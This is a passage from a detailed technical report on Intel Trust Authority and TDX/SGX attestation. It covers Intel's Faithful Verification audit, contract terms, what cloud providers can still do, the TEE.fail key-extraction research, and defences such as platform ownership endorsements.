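The draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after attestation, and that GPUs don't share confidential data directly over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. The second assumption suits the H100 because its NVLink traffic is unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. But Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, and a model too large for one GPU may well need NVLink. The draft's trust model doesn't yet cover GPUs that share confidential data over an encrypted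 NVLink connection.

The sample token in the draft also shows that a platform can get a favourable status despite known problems. The token's overall status and the status of its TDX section are both "affirming", the favourable result, although the platform is OutOfDate with two security advisories. The GPU section is "affirming" too, although the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses or for some of its firmware. A key server that read only the status would release the model's key to this machine. The sample is rough, and even mixes values from a Hopper and a Blackwell GPU, so a finished verifier may behave differently.

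## How can a customer check Intel's verifier?

The company in the earlier example releases its model's key because of a token from Intel, so it has good reason to ask what produced the token. Intel offers an audit for this, called Faithful Verification, which provides good evidence that Intel's service ran software Intel had approved. But outsiders can't find out what that software does, and Intel promises very little in its service agreement if the software goes wrong.

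### How Faithful Verification works

Intel divides Trust Authority into microservices, which are small programs that each do one part of the work. The ones that produce tokens run in SGX enclaves. Intel's *Faithful Verification tool* (2024) describes how a customer can audit them:

1. When a microservice starts, Intel's system collects a quote from its enclave, the collateral for checking that quote, the rules in force at the time, and an ID for this running copy of the microservice.
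2. The system saves these records in a database backed by a ledger. Normally, the operator of a ledger can add entries but can't secretly rewrite old ones.
3. The system releases what Intel calls "protected assets" to the microservice only if its enclave meets the rules.
4. When Trust Authority issues a token, it lists the IDs of the microservices that took part in a claim called `verifier_instance_ids`.
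5. The customer gives the token to Intel's audit tool, a command-line program for Linux. The tool requests an audit report, which Trust Authority compiles from the ledger.
6. The tool checks each quote in the report with the DCAP libraries and collateral from Intel's PCS. It also compares each enclave's measurements with a permit list, which contains the values Intel has approved.

If a microservice passes both tests in the sixth step, the tool labels it "faithful". These tests don't use Trust Authority's own quote-checking component, so a fault in that component can't make a bad quote pass the audit.

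### The sample report and the failed example

Intel's sample report covers three microservices: `appraisal-service`, `quote-verification-service` and `tee-caching-service`. Judging by their names, they apply policies, check quotes and store data for reuse. For each one, the tool confirms that the quote is valid and that the measurements match the permit list.

| Part of the report | Contents of the sample |
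|---|---|
| Record for each microservice | ID, name, SGX quote, registration date, processor model code and permit list version |
| Permit list | The enclave hash (MRENCLAVE), the signer (MRSIGNER) and a software version for each of six microservices |
| Collateral | Certificates, revocation lists and version data that Intel collected on 10 January 2023 |
| Evidence for the report itself | A quote from the enclave that issued the report |

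The three microservices registered within about a minute of each other on 2 February 2023, and Trust Authority produced the report on 7 February, so the quotes were five days old. On its overview page, Intel promises evidence that each enclave matched its policy "at the exact time the token was generated", but the sample contains only evidence from startup.

The old quote still identifies the program, but it wouldn't reveal a later attack on it. Intel's *Relying party integration guide* (2023) mentions that a controller also challenges the microservices periodically and records the results. Those results might help, but the sample report doesn't include them.

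Intel's documentation also shows a failed audit. The tool first confirms the quote for the report itself but warns that the platform needs software hardening. It then rejects the quotes of all three microservices with the same error code, 0xe022. All three still match the permit list, but the tool marks each one "not faithful" because a microservice must pass both tests.

A quote's measurements can't be trusted if the quote isn't valid, so the tool correctly rejects these microservices. Intel's page doesn't explain the error code. Since all three failed in the same way, a shared problem with certificates or collateral seems more likely than three separate break-ins. A customer who saw this result would have to investigate before deciding whether an attack had occurred.

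The hardening warning doesn't stop the audit. Intel states that it has made the software changes that apply to Trust Authority, but customers have to trust that statement because they can't confirm the changes from a quote.

### What a "faithful" result proves

A faithful result shows that genuine SGX enclaves with hashes approved by Intel registered under the IDs in the token. How much this is worth depends on what has gone wrong:

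| Problem | Likely result of the audit |
|---|---|
| An administrator at the hosting company runs an altered microservice | Not faithful, because the hash isn't on the permit list |
| A microservice runs outside an enclave | Not faithful, because it can't produce a valid quote |
| An approved microservice contains a bug | Faithful |
| Intel approves a malicious microservice | Faithful |
| Someone with the token-signing key forges a token and copies genuine IDs into it | Probably faithful |

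The audit is therefore most useful against people who can interfere with the service's machines but can't change what Intel approves. They could include an employee at the hosting company, or an Intel engineer with access to the servers but not the permit list.

To learn what an approved hash stands for, an outsider would need the enclave's source code and a way to rebuild the enclave and get the same hash. Intel does not appear to have published the source code for the service's enclaves. It documents its client libraries, tools and programming interface, but the documentation's table of contents has no entry for the service's own code or for rebuilding it. Outsiders can't look up the version labels in the permit list, such as "v0.5.3-b3027a6-5132d8f", which look like references to Intel's internal code history.

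The June 2025 service agreement also forbids customers to reverse engineer the service or try to derive its source code, except where the law overrides the ban. CENSUS could rebuild Intel's quoting enclave because Intel publishes that code. Intel could allow the same check of the service, which would probably improve the audit more than any other change.

Intel writes the permit list, and Trust Authority supplies it in the audit report. Nothing in the documentation suggests that an outside party has to approve changes to the list, or that the public can inspect the ledger. Whoever controls the list can make any enclave pass, so the ledger protects customers only if it would expose a change that Intel wanted to hide.

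Customers could get some protection by saving their audit reports and comparing them with one another. If Intel ran a special enclave for one customer, that enclave's hash would be missing from everyone else's reports. But the service agreement classifies "reports" associated with the service as Intel's confidential information. On a literal reading, that includes audit reports, so customers may need Intel's permission to share them.

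The audit identifies the microservices by the IDs in the token, so the customer needs to know that only those microservices could have signed the token. Intel (2025) publishes its public signing keys with their IDs and algorithms, but the sample entry includes no quote or other evidence from an enclave. The "protected assets" that Intel releases only to approved microservices may include the private key, but Intel doesn't say so.

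Anyone who obtained that key could write a false token and copy the IDs from a genuine one. As Intel describes it, the ledger records each microservice when it starts, not the tokens it issues, so the tool would find good records for the copied IDs and presumably report the microservices as faithful.

Intel could close much of this gap with the method it offers its customers. The enclave that signs tokens could put a hash of its public key in the report data of its quote, and the tool could check the token's signature against that key. This would show that the signing key belongs to an approved enclave, although customers would still need the source code to confirm that the private key never leaves the enclave.

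According to Intel's 2023 guide, the tool can verify that the attester's quote is valid. But the only quotes in the sample report are from Intel's microservices, and the sample output doesn't mention the attester. Customers who want to know whether Trust Authority judged their machines correctly still have to check the original quotes, as CENSUS recommends. The audit also doesn't cover NVIDIA's service, so it leaves out the GPU check in the standard flow.

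### Running the audit in practice

The tool can only audit a token that already exists, but the key server can run the tool before releasing the key. In Intel's recommended workflow, the audit is an optional step between verifying the token's signature and checking its policy results.

This would be awkward for a key server that handles many requests. According to Intel's 2023 guide, the tool runs only from the command line. The service's programming interface can supply the audit report, but the key server would then need its own software to check it. Each report also requires an attestation API key. A key server that receives tokens in the passport model doesn't otherwise need a Trust Authority account, so a business partner might need to open one just to run the audit.

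The key server probably doesn't need to audit every token. The records describe running microservices, so it could audit each new ID once, save the result, and repeat the audit only when Intel discloses a new SGX flaw. This would also help it stay under the service's limit of 1,000 requests in five minutes.

Intel keeps the records for two years and can't produce reports for older tokens. A company that may have to justify a key release more than two years later, for example to a regulator, should save the report when it receives the token. The tool has an option for this. The saved file includes the full quotes, so the company can check them directly with DCAP instead of relying on the tool's result.

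The customer should also be careful when downloading the tool, because Intel supplies the program, its signature and the signing certificate in one zip file. Intel's instructions include a step for checking the signature with the certificate's public key, but no step for checking who issued the certificate. An attacker who replaced the whole zip file could include their own certificate, and the signature check would succeed.

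The instructions may no longer work as written. They date from June 2024 and configure DCAP to use version 3 of the PCS interface, which Intel scheduled to end on 30 April 2026. If Intel kept to that schedule, a customer who follows the instructions exactly can't fetch the collateral needed to finish the audit. Entering the address of a newer version might fix this if the tool and the installed libraries support it.

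Intel's release history doesn't list any update to the tool up to November 2025. Intel's overview still presents Faithful Verification as a main reason to trust the service, so the company should try an audit early on, before it has an incident to investigate. (The tool may seem to hang if it can't reach PCS.)

### Where the service runs

Intel operates Trust Authority, but at least part of it runs on public clouds. The service agreement lists Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as hosting subcontractors, with processing in the United States and, for the EU, in Ireland and Germany.

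The list appears in a schedule about personal data, such as the names and email addresses of a customer's employees. The list doesn't show whether the enclaves that produce tokens run on Amazon's machines, Microsoft's or Intel's own, and no public source seems to answer this. Azure rents out virtual machines with SGX, so the enclaves could run there. Under the same schedule, personal data will be stored in the United States, which an EU customer might not expect after choosing the EU region.

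Suppose the company rents its server from Azure and uses Trust Authority because it doesn't want Microsoft to verify Microsoft's own machines. If Trust Authority's enclaves also run on Azure, Microsoft hosts both the workload and the verifier. Intel would still control the verifier's software, and SGX should prevent Microsoft's administrators from reading or changing what happens inside the enclaves. Faithful Verification would help most in this case, because it could expose an altered microservice even if the host had installed it. It wouldn't help with availability, since a single Azure outage could stop both the server and the verifier.

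In the sample audit report, all three microservices have the processor model code 00606A000000, which appears to belong to Ice Lake, Intel's server generation from 2021. The sample is from early 2023, before the service's general release, so Intel may have changed the hardware since. A customer can find the current code in its own report.

### What happens when Intel retires SGX

Intel's plan to drop SGX doesn't immediately threaten Trust Authority. Diamond Rapids, the last generation with SGX, is due to launch in 2027, according to *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Roach, 2026). One of Intel's partners had a server running on the new processor at SC26, a trade show held in November. Support for existing platforms is due to last into the early 2030s, so Intel has several years to move the service to other technology.

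LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets Intel's decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. AMD's technology protects whole virtual machines, but small enclaves are simpler to audit.

Antipov warns that organisations which use SGX to verify particular software components will have to reconsider their security design. Intel is one of them, because Trust Authority's permit list currently identifies each microservice by the hash of one enclave. If Intel moved the microservices into trust domains, the list would also have to cover the virtual firmware, the operating system and the programs loaded later. Bugs in much more code could then affect a token, and customers would have more measurements to interpret.

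If Intel rebuilt the service in trust domains on a public cloud, a customer auditing Intel's verifier might have to trust the cloud provider's virtual firmware, even though the verifier was supposed to be independent of that provider. Intel could avoid this by using its own servers or supplying its own firmware.

Intel doesn't appear to have published a plan for replacing Trust Authority's enclaves. Rebuilding them would be a good opportunity to publish their source code, and customers who depend on Faithful Verification should ask Intel whether it will do so.

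### What the ISO certificate covers

Intel also points to its certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The standard requires an organisation to identify its security risks, choose controls and check that people follow them. An outside company, SGS, carried out the assessment, so the assurance doesn't depend only on Intel's own claims.

The SGS certificate covers the management system that Intel uses to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its attestation and platform assurance services. It refers to a "Statement of Applicability" from September 2025, which lists the controls that apply. A customer would need that statement to know what the assessors looked at, and can ask Intel for a copy.

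SGS lists two sites, both in California. The Santa Clara site covers headquarters, senior management and legal work, and the Folsom site is a development lab. The certificate lists no data centre. It gives some assurance about how Intel's staff handle access, changes and incidents, which matters because people at Intel decide what goes on the permit list.

The certificate expired in September 2026, three years after SGS issued the first one. In December 2026, Intel's product page still described the service as certified, but no renewed certificate appears to be public. Intel may have renewed it without posting the new version, so a company that needs the certification for its own compliance should ask for the current document.

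### What Intel promises in the contract

Intel's marketing describes a neutral verifier that gives customers confidence in their workloads. The June 2025 agreement commits Intel to much less:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Warranty | Intel provides the service "as is" and doesn't warrant that its information is accurate or complete |
| Liability | Each side's total liability is limited to $25,000, with some exceptions |
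| Changes | Intel can change the service or amend the agreement without notice |
| Termination | Intel can end the agreement for any reason with prior written notice, but there is no minimum notice period |
| Usage data | Intel owns the data it collects about how customers use the service |
| Uptime | No commitment |

The agreement excludes claims for lost business, lost profits and lost data, even if Intel could have foreseen the losses. If Trust Authority wrongly reported that a machine was safe and the company lost its model as a result, most of its loss would probably fall into those categories, so it might not recover even $25,000. The limit also favours Intel, because it doesn't apply if the customer breaks the licence restrictions or has to cover claims that others bring against Intel.

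The customer also has to accept that it hasn't relied on any promise outside the agreement. The agreement doesn't promise that the service is independent or that its tokens are correct, so a customer would find it hard to base a contract claim on Intel's statements about neutrality. Intel can inspect a customer's compliance records once a year, and more often if it suspects a breach, but the customer has no right to inspect Intel's. Unless Intel separately agrees to something else, Faithful Verification is the customer's only way to examine the service.

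Terms like these are a poor fit for a service that controls access to decryption keys. They are common for free online services, and a customer that pays for support may be able to negotiate better ones.

In a brief from the month of the service's general release, Intel's partner Noname Security (2023) listed a service-level agreement with 99.95% uptime, which would allow about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The 2025 agreement contains no such figure and replaces all earlier agreements on the same subject. A customer that can't tolerate an outage needs a separate written commitment from Intel or a second verifier, such as its own installation of DCAP.

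Under the agreement, Intel can use usage data however it likes, as long as it doesn't reveal to a third party that the data relates solely to a particular customer. The data includes which resources a customer uses and how they perform, so Intel could learn how often a company's workloads request attestation. Intel may use content that the customer uploads only to provide the service.

### Who can use the service

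The free subscriptions are for customers using TEEs on Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud, and Intel doesn't offer support to customers outside those three clouds. Intel also names two software vendors, Thales and Proximus, in the answer about free use on its product page, but doesn't explain what their customers get.

The terms for a company with its own servers are less clear. Intel's overview describes the whole platform as free and says it works on customers' own hardware, but the product page limits free use to "select" cloud providers. Such a company should confirm the price and support with Intel. Paid support is an option, but the 2025 agreement told customers to ask their Intel representative how they could buy it "in the future".

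Intel excludes customers who reside in China, whichever processor they use. According to Antipov, Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Cloud both offer TDX, so a company there can rent a trust domain from them but has to use another verifier. The agreement also bars all customers from uploading content directly related to military, law enforcement or national security purposes, so some public bodies that handle sensitive data may not be able to use the service under the standard terms.

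## What can the cloud provider still do when Intel runs the verifier?

When Intel runs the verifier, the cloud provider can no longer approve its own machines. To pass off an unprotected server as a trust domain, it would need a quote whose signature traces back to Intel, which it can't produce by changing its own software. Intel lists this separation between provider and verifier first among the reasons to choose Trust Authority.

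But the provider still owns the server, runs the hypervisor and usually supplies the firmware that starts the customer's virtual machine. Suppose the company with the encrypted AI model rents a trust domain and gets its tokens from Intel. The provider keeps these powers:

| What the provider controls | What it could do | What Intel's check would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Stop or restart the trust domain | Nothing, since attestation doesn't cover availability |
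| Patches | Delay updates to microcode and firmware | A poor TCB status, once Intel has published the fix |
| Guest firmware | Supply firmware with a hidden weakness | Nothing, if the provider also published the reference value |
| The machinery that produces quotes | Withhold or delay a quote | A missing token, without the reason |
| Network and storage | Block, record or redirect traffic | Nothing |
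| The building | Attach equipment to the server's memory | Nothing, until Intel revokes the platform's certificate |

Some of these powers mainly threaten the company's uptime. If the provider is slow to patch, the company's key server can refuse the machine, but the company can't install microcode itself, so it has to wait or move elsewhere. The provider also sets up the quoting enclave and the software around it, and Intel addresses that part of its TDX setup guide to infrastructure providers. The provider can't alter a quote undetected, but it can fail to deliver one, which keeps the model offline without exposing it.

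The hypervisor also carries all of the trust domain's network and disk traffic. Encryption hides the contents but not the timing, amount or destination. Rezabek adds that some attacks work entirely through the hypervisor and let an attacker infer what a protected program is doing.

### Firmware that records its own measurements

Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined five confidential virtual machine offerings on Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud to find out whether customers could use them without trusting the provider. They assumed that the provider controlled all the host's software and that the processor worked as designed. They found that customers still had to trust the provider in all five.

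Of the five, only Google's used TDX, so that result applies most directly to Trust Authority. Its measurements were also the best of the five, because they were detailed enough to identify a particular virtual machine. Customers could get quotes from the hardware, without going through a Google service, and check them with open-source tools.

The weakness was Google's closed-source firmware. Customers already rely on Google for the firmware's reference value, and Eisoldt and colleagues point out that the firmware also records the later measurements, including the kernel's. Malicious firmware could load an altered kernel but record the hash of the correct one. Trust Authority would then replay the event log, find that it matched the registers, and report the hash the customer expected.

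Publishing the firmware's source code wouldn't be enough by itself. AWS publishes this code, and the survey found that customers could reproduce the measurement. But the hardware measured only the firmware, and customers had no independent way to check the operating system that loaded next.

The host can also influence a virtual machine through ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's kernel runs with access to its private memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a practitioner at the blockchain company Ritual, discusses an attack called BadAML that uses these programs. Intel's reference firmware can measure the tables into RTMR0, but Google publishes no signed values to compare them with. The security firm Edgeless Systems reproduced the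 attack on its own AMD hardware, not on Google Cloud. Its test shows how a dishonest host could attack a virtual machine, but it is not a known breach of Google's machines.

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that these offerings are, strictly speaking, superfluous for customers who need to exclude the provider. They are right about some customers. The German health agency gematik, for instance, requires technical measures that stop infrastructure providers from accessing cryptographic keys in systems such as electronic patient records. An Intel token for a machine with closed Google firmware wouldn't prove that Google can't access the keys.

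For most other customers, the conclusion is too harsh. Without a TEE, a single administrator might be able to copy the model from memory, but a TEE would force that administrator to get malicious firmware through Google's release and signing process or find a flaw in the existing version. Eisoldt and colleagues acknowledge that in some joint projects, such as anti-money-laundering work, the participants want protection from one another and regard the cloud as neutral.

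A government could still order a provider to cooperate. The survey mentions the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that a provider stores abroad. The Ritual post quotes Dionna Glaze, who led much of Google's work on firmware transparency before she left the company, as saying that confidential computing is for making compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". That aim is more modest than removing the need to trust the host, but it is closer to what these machines deliver.

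### Azure puts Microsoft's code inside the trust domain

On Google Cloud, the provider's code inside the trust domain is mainly firmware. Azure adds a paravisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the customer's operating system but inside the memory that TDX protects. The paravisor supplies virtual devices, including the virtual TPM that records how the operating system started. Microsoft writes the paravisor, so a trust domain on Azure always contains the cloud provider's code.

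This affects what Intel can verify. Intel's overview of Trust Domain Integrity and its Azure tutorial, Intel (2025), describe the following chain:

1. The paravisor creates a signing key for the virtual TPM.
2. It places the public half of this key in the runtime data that accompanies the TDX quote. The quote contains a hash of that data.
3. As the virtual machine starts, the TPM's registers record its measurements, including the kernel's. The TPM signs them with its key.
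4. Intel's client collects the TDX quote and the TPM's evidence, both of which the paravisor makes available.
5. Trust Authority checks the TDX quote, takes the TPM's public key from the runtime data and uses it to check the TPM's signature.

The order matters because Trust Authority has no basis for trusting the TPM's key without the TDX quote. It therefore rejects TPM evidence from Azure if the client leaves out the TDX evidence.

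If the paravisor is trustworthy, the chain extends Intel's hardware guarantee to the customer's kernel. If it isn't, it could put false values in the TPM's registers and sign them with the genuine key. Trust Authority would accept the signature as valid and copy the false values into a token. The list of files the operating system has used, which Azure machines record by default, depends on the paravisor in the same way.

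On Azure, a matching MRTD shows only that the paravisor hasn't changed since the customer recorded the value. Microsoft confirms that the hardware report on its confidential machines measures the paravisor, and according to the Ritual post, MRTD covers the paravisor's binary but not the customer's operating system. Intel's overview calls the same value a measurement of the virtual BIOS.

Azure also decides what goes into the report data. It uses a hash of Microsoft's own block of runtime data, and the customer's hash is only one field in that block. To confirm that a public key came from the trust domain, the company's key server has to rely on Microsoft's software to fill in that field correctly.

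A more serious complaint in the survey was that the paravisor on Azure's AMD machines requested the hardware report once at startup and stored it, so the customer couldn't include a fresh nonce. Eisoldt and colleagues left out Azure's TDX machines because those were still in preview. The complaint doesn't directly apply to TDX machines, since Intel's client does put the customer's hash into the runtime data.

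The survey also criticized the paravisor for being closed source. That has partly changed. When Microsoft made its newer TDX machines generally available, it said they were the first Azure confidential machines to use OpenHCL, its open-source paravisor, so outsiders can now check the code for flaws. But the Ritual post found no way to rebuild OpenHCL and match the result to the measurement in a quote, so a customer still can't confirm that its machine is running the published version.

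### The adapter for Azure Attestation clients

Many Azure applications already use Microsoft Azure Attestation, Microsoft's hosted verifier. They expect a specific request format and token type, so switching to Intel's verifier would normally mean changing code. Intel provides an adapter to avoid much of this work, which its programming reference documents as the Microsoft Attestation Adapter Service.

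The adapter lets Trust Authority check evidence from software written for Azure Attestation. The tokens use the signature algorithm that this software expects, but the software must still accept Intel's signing keys instead of Microsoft's. If it accepted both, an attacker could choose which verifier to satisfy.

The adapter changes who issues the verdict, but it leaves the paravisor in place and doesn't give customers a verifier they can inspect. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Azure Attestation runs in an SGX enclave and includes a quote from that enclave in its certificate, but that customers can compare the enclave's hash only with a value from Microsoft. Intel's service has the same limitation with its own permit list. The benefit of switching is that Intel doesn't also host the customer's machine.

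### TEE.fail and forged quotes

All of these software checks assume that nobody can extract a platform's signing key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC announced that they had extracted signing keys from recent servers in an attack they called TEE.fail. *Poster*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, summarises the results. The equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and the server's owner has both.

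The team extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from Intel machines with the status UpToDate. This key certifies the key that signs a quote. With it, the team could sign SGX or TDX evidence containing any measurements, without using a TEE.

Shortly before TEE.fail, two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap came from a Georgia Tech and Purdue team that overlapped with TEE.fail's, and Battering RAM came from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works against DDR5, the memory in current servers, so it also affects TDX. According to Intel's announcement, the affected products are fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6.

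The researchers also defeated the GPU check. They presented genuine NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running their workloads without protection. The GPU in the evidence was real, and they could forge the CPU-side measurements that normally tie the GPU to the trust domain.

Their summary lists several systems they attacked, including dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in trust domains, and BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. It doesn't mention Intel Trust Authority, so there is no published demonstration that the service accepts a forged quote, but there is little reason to think it would refuse one. According to the Ritual post, a forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements passed standard DCAP verification with the status UpToDate. Trust Authority follows the same certificates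 to the same Intel root and uses the same version data.

Other verifiers have the same problem. Microsoft's, Google's and a customer's own installation of DCAP all accept a TDX quote because Intel has certified the platform's key. If an attacker has that key, switching verifiers or using two of them won't help. Comparing the token with the original quote, as CENSUS advises, won't help either, because the quote itself is false.

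The attack could also weaken the audit of Trust Authority, because the audit relies on SGX quotes from Intel's own enclaves. Someone with physical access to Trust Authority's servers could in principle forge those quotes or read the enclaves' secrets. No one has reported such an attack, but the possibility makes Intel's choice of data centres matter to its customers too.

### Intel's reply

Intel does not regard these attacks as flaws in its products. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) explained that the memory encryption in its server processors offers only limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed data. Intel had stated this limit in 2021 and did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. A day later, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the new results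 had not changed Intel's position. AMD views attacks on its own processors similarly.

Intel hasn't always drawn the line so clearly. An early Intel white paper on TDX listed active attacks on memory interfaces among the limited physical attacks that TDX helps customers defend against. A customer who read only that paper could reasonably have expected more protection than the 2025 statements offer.

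The usual TCB recovery can't help, because there is no fix to install. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption in current processors through microcode. A vulnerable machine can therefore remain UpToDate, and anyone who relies on Intel's tokens can't exclude it with an appraisal policy based on the TCB status, the TCB date or the advisories.

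Intel does offer one technical measure, a mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that adds cryptographic integrity checks to memory. Intel says this can give additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which tamper with memory, but makes no such claim about WireTap, which only reads encrypted memory, or about TEE.fail, which extends WireTap's approach.

Beyond that, Intel expects relying parties to "understand the physical protection properties" of the machines they trust. This is sensible advice, but a standard attestation quote does little to help them follow it.

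### Why the machine's location matters

A TDX quote identifies the processor and the software but not the building they are in. Before 2025 a customer might have considered this a minor omission, since the hardware was supposed to protect the workload wherever it ran. After TEE.fail, a quote from a server in a guarded data centre deserves more trust than the same quote from a server in an unguarded place.

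The Ritual post explains that anyone can download Google Cloud's firmware and start a trust domain with it on their own TDX server. The resulting quote would look like one from Google, because Google signs nothing that ties the quote to its premises. Trust Authority's `gcp_compliant_cvm` claim doesn't appear to solve this, because it depends on the MRTD, which would be the same on that person's server. According to the post, Google was working on a way to tie quotes to its own machines.

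Azure has something closer to evidence of location. Microsoft's certificate authority issues a certificate for the virtual TPM's key, and a customer can check it to confirm that the key belongs to an Azure machine. Intel's tutorial describes checking the TPM's signature with the key in the runtime data but doesn't mention this certificate, so a company that wants the assurance would need to add that check.

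How much the risk matters depends on who has the server. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and several layers of access control, so an outsider would find it very hard to bring in equipment and attach it to the right machine. An insider might manage it, but would probably need help and would risk leaving traces. Manifold Labs, described earlier, has a much harder problem because the machines it uses belong to anonymous providers. An owner who extracted a key could forge a quote with the expected measurements, collect the disk key and read the customer's data.

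Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers list the individual processors they know are in secure places and refuse all others. A Trust Authority policy can't apply such a list, because Intel doesn't include a platform identifier in the claims that policies can read. The key server would have to read the identifier from the quote's certificate, so it would need the quote as well as the token.

### Proof of Cloud

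Few customers can inspect a data centre and write down the identifiers of its processors, so several proposals would let someone else vouch for their location. One of these, Rezabek's Data Center Execution Assurance, produces a "Proof of Cloud" by combining the TDX quote with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified.

In the version for a whole rented server, the process works roughly like this:

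1. As the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the firmware and the hypervisor into the server's physical TPM.
2. The provider has issued a certificate for that TPM, which identifies the server as part of its infrastructure.
3. The design links the virtual TPM to the physical one by making its signing key available only if the host has the expected measurements.
4. The trust domain's own start-up leaves a record in two places: the TDX registers and the virtual TPM.
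5. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the two records. The kernel, for example, appears in RTMR1 and in TPM registers 2 to 5.

If the records agree, the verifier has evidence that the trust domain runs on a server the provider has certified. The two sets of registers don't always contain identical values, so software in the trust domain may have to reconstruct them from the event log before comparing them. Rezabek built a prototype on Google's TDX servers. The method doesn't suit Azure's current design, because the paravisor's TPM and the TDX quote cover different components.

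The proposal makes the provider a trusted party again. Rezabek acknowledges this and argues that a large cloud company has far more to lose than to gain from attacking its own servers. The argument is strong for an ordinary customer of a large cloud, but weaker when the provider is a small hosting company or when a government could order the provider to cooperate.

The customer has to trust the provider with less than if the provider ran the verifier alone. Intel's certificates still have to support the measurements, so the provider can't pass off the wrong software as the right software with its signature alone. But it could certify a server outside its data centre or tamper with one inside it. Rezabek notes that if the TPM evidence were worthless, the customer would be left with the protection of an ordinary TDX quote.

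"Proof of Cloud" is also the name of an alliance of blockchain projects. Its members keep a registry of servers, and so far they rely on people visiting sites to confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. According to the Ritual post, the alliance plans to add cryptographic evidence based on Rezabek's design, but it was using neither that evidence nor continuous monitoring. The public also could not search the registry. Human inspection doesn't depend on the provider's signature, but it would be difficult to repeat for every processor in a large cloud.

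### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel has since developed its own method. In July 2026, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney of Intel published a draft, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. It specifies a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider.

SGX and TDX evidence already contains an identifier for the platform. The endorsement pairs that identifier with the owner's name, and the owner or someone acting for it signs the pair. If the signature is valid and the identifier matches the one in the evidence, the verifier reports the owner's name. The company's key server could then refuse any machine that its chosen cloud provider doesn't own. Intel doesn't sign the endorsement, so the customer needs another reason to trust the signer's certificate. The draft leaves that decision to each deployment.

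An attacker could still forge quotes using their own server, but could not get a large cloud provider to sign an endorsement of that server. The endorsement wouldn't help if someone extracted a key from a machine the provider owned.

An endorsement can also go out of date. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement, so each one remains valid until it expires, and Intel's tool sets a lifetime of five years by default. If a provider signs an endorsement with that lifetime for a server and sells the server two years later, the endorsement will still name the provider for another three years. Bronk and colleagues recommend resetting the platform when it changes hands, which gives it a new identifier that the old endorsement doesn't match. They also advise issuers to choose shorter lifetimes.

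The reset could also help an owner whose platform key has leaked, a case Elod raised on Intel's public forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. After a reset, the owner could endorse only the new identifier and let the old endorsement expire. But a relying party that doesn't check endorsements would still accept quotes signed under the old key until Intel revoked that key's certificate.

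The method is still new. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel moderator Benny_Intel announced a first version of the tool that could extract platform identifiers. The contents list of Trust Authority's documentation has no entry for ownership endorsements, so customers will probably have to check them separately for now.

### Diverted connections

The provider's control of the network is another problem, even for customers who use attested TLS, in which the quote contains a hash of the server's key. SC Media reported a vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, that lets an attacker divert such a connection to another machine.

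Diversion is possible because attestation shows what kind of machine is at the other end of a connection, but not necessarily which one. Suppose the company's staff send confidential questions to the AI model in its trust domain. An attacker sets up another TDX server with an exact copy of the company's software and redirects the connection there. The copy creates its own key and puts the key's hash in its own quote. Trust Authority issues an accurate token, and the measurements and key both match, so the staff have a secure connection to the attacker's server instead of the company's trust domain.

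An exact copy does limited harm if its hardware protects its secrets. But the owner of the second server can physically attack it and read the data it receives. An attacker who instead stole the original server's private key could present that server's genuine quote from a machine with no TEE.

Eisoldt and colleagues describe the underlying weakness as a missing identity. A customer who can't give a virtual machine its own identity can't tell whether the machine they are using is the one that supplied the evidence.

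A relying party can reduce the risk with checks that Intel's token doesn't replace:

- **Check the server's identity as well as its attestation.** The client can require an ordinary certificate for the expected domain name, or a key that the company has already linked to that server. The company shouldn't hand this credential to every machine that passes attestation, because the attacker's copy would pass too.
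- **Restrict the platforms.** The client can accept only listed processors, or only those with an endorsement from the expected owner. This is the most direct defence against an exact copy on the attacker's hardware.
- **Tie the evidence to the connection.** The client can send a new nonce each time and require the quote to include a value that comes from that particular TLS session. A stolen key and an old quote would then not be enough. An exact copy could still pass, so this check doesn't replace the others.

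The client or key server has to make these checks itself, because a Trust Authority appraisal policy can't. A company that uses someone else's attested TLS software should also ask the supplier whether CVE-2026-33697 affects that software.

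## Does Intel's position as chip maker undo the independence?

Intel has five roles when Trust Authority checks a trust domain, and a customer can avoid only one of them by choosing a different verifier.

| Intel's role | What the customer relies on Intel for | Can another verifier take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the processor | Memory protection that works and has no back door | No |
| Signs the TDX module and the quoting enclave | Components that record and sign measurements honestly | No |
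| Certifies platform keys | Certificates only for genuine processors | No |
| Decides which patch level is current | Prompt and honest reports of flaws | No, though it can add stricter rules |
| Runs the verifier | Accurate tokens and a well-guarded signing key | Yes |

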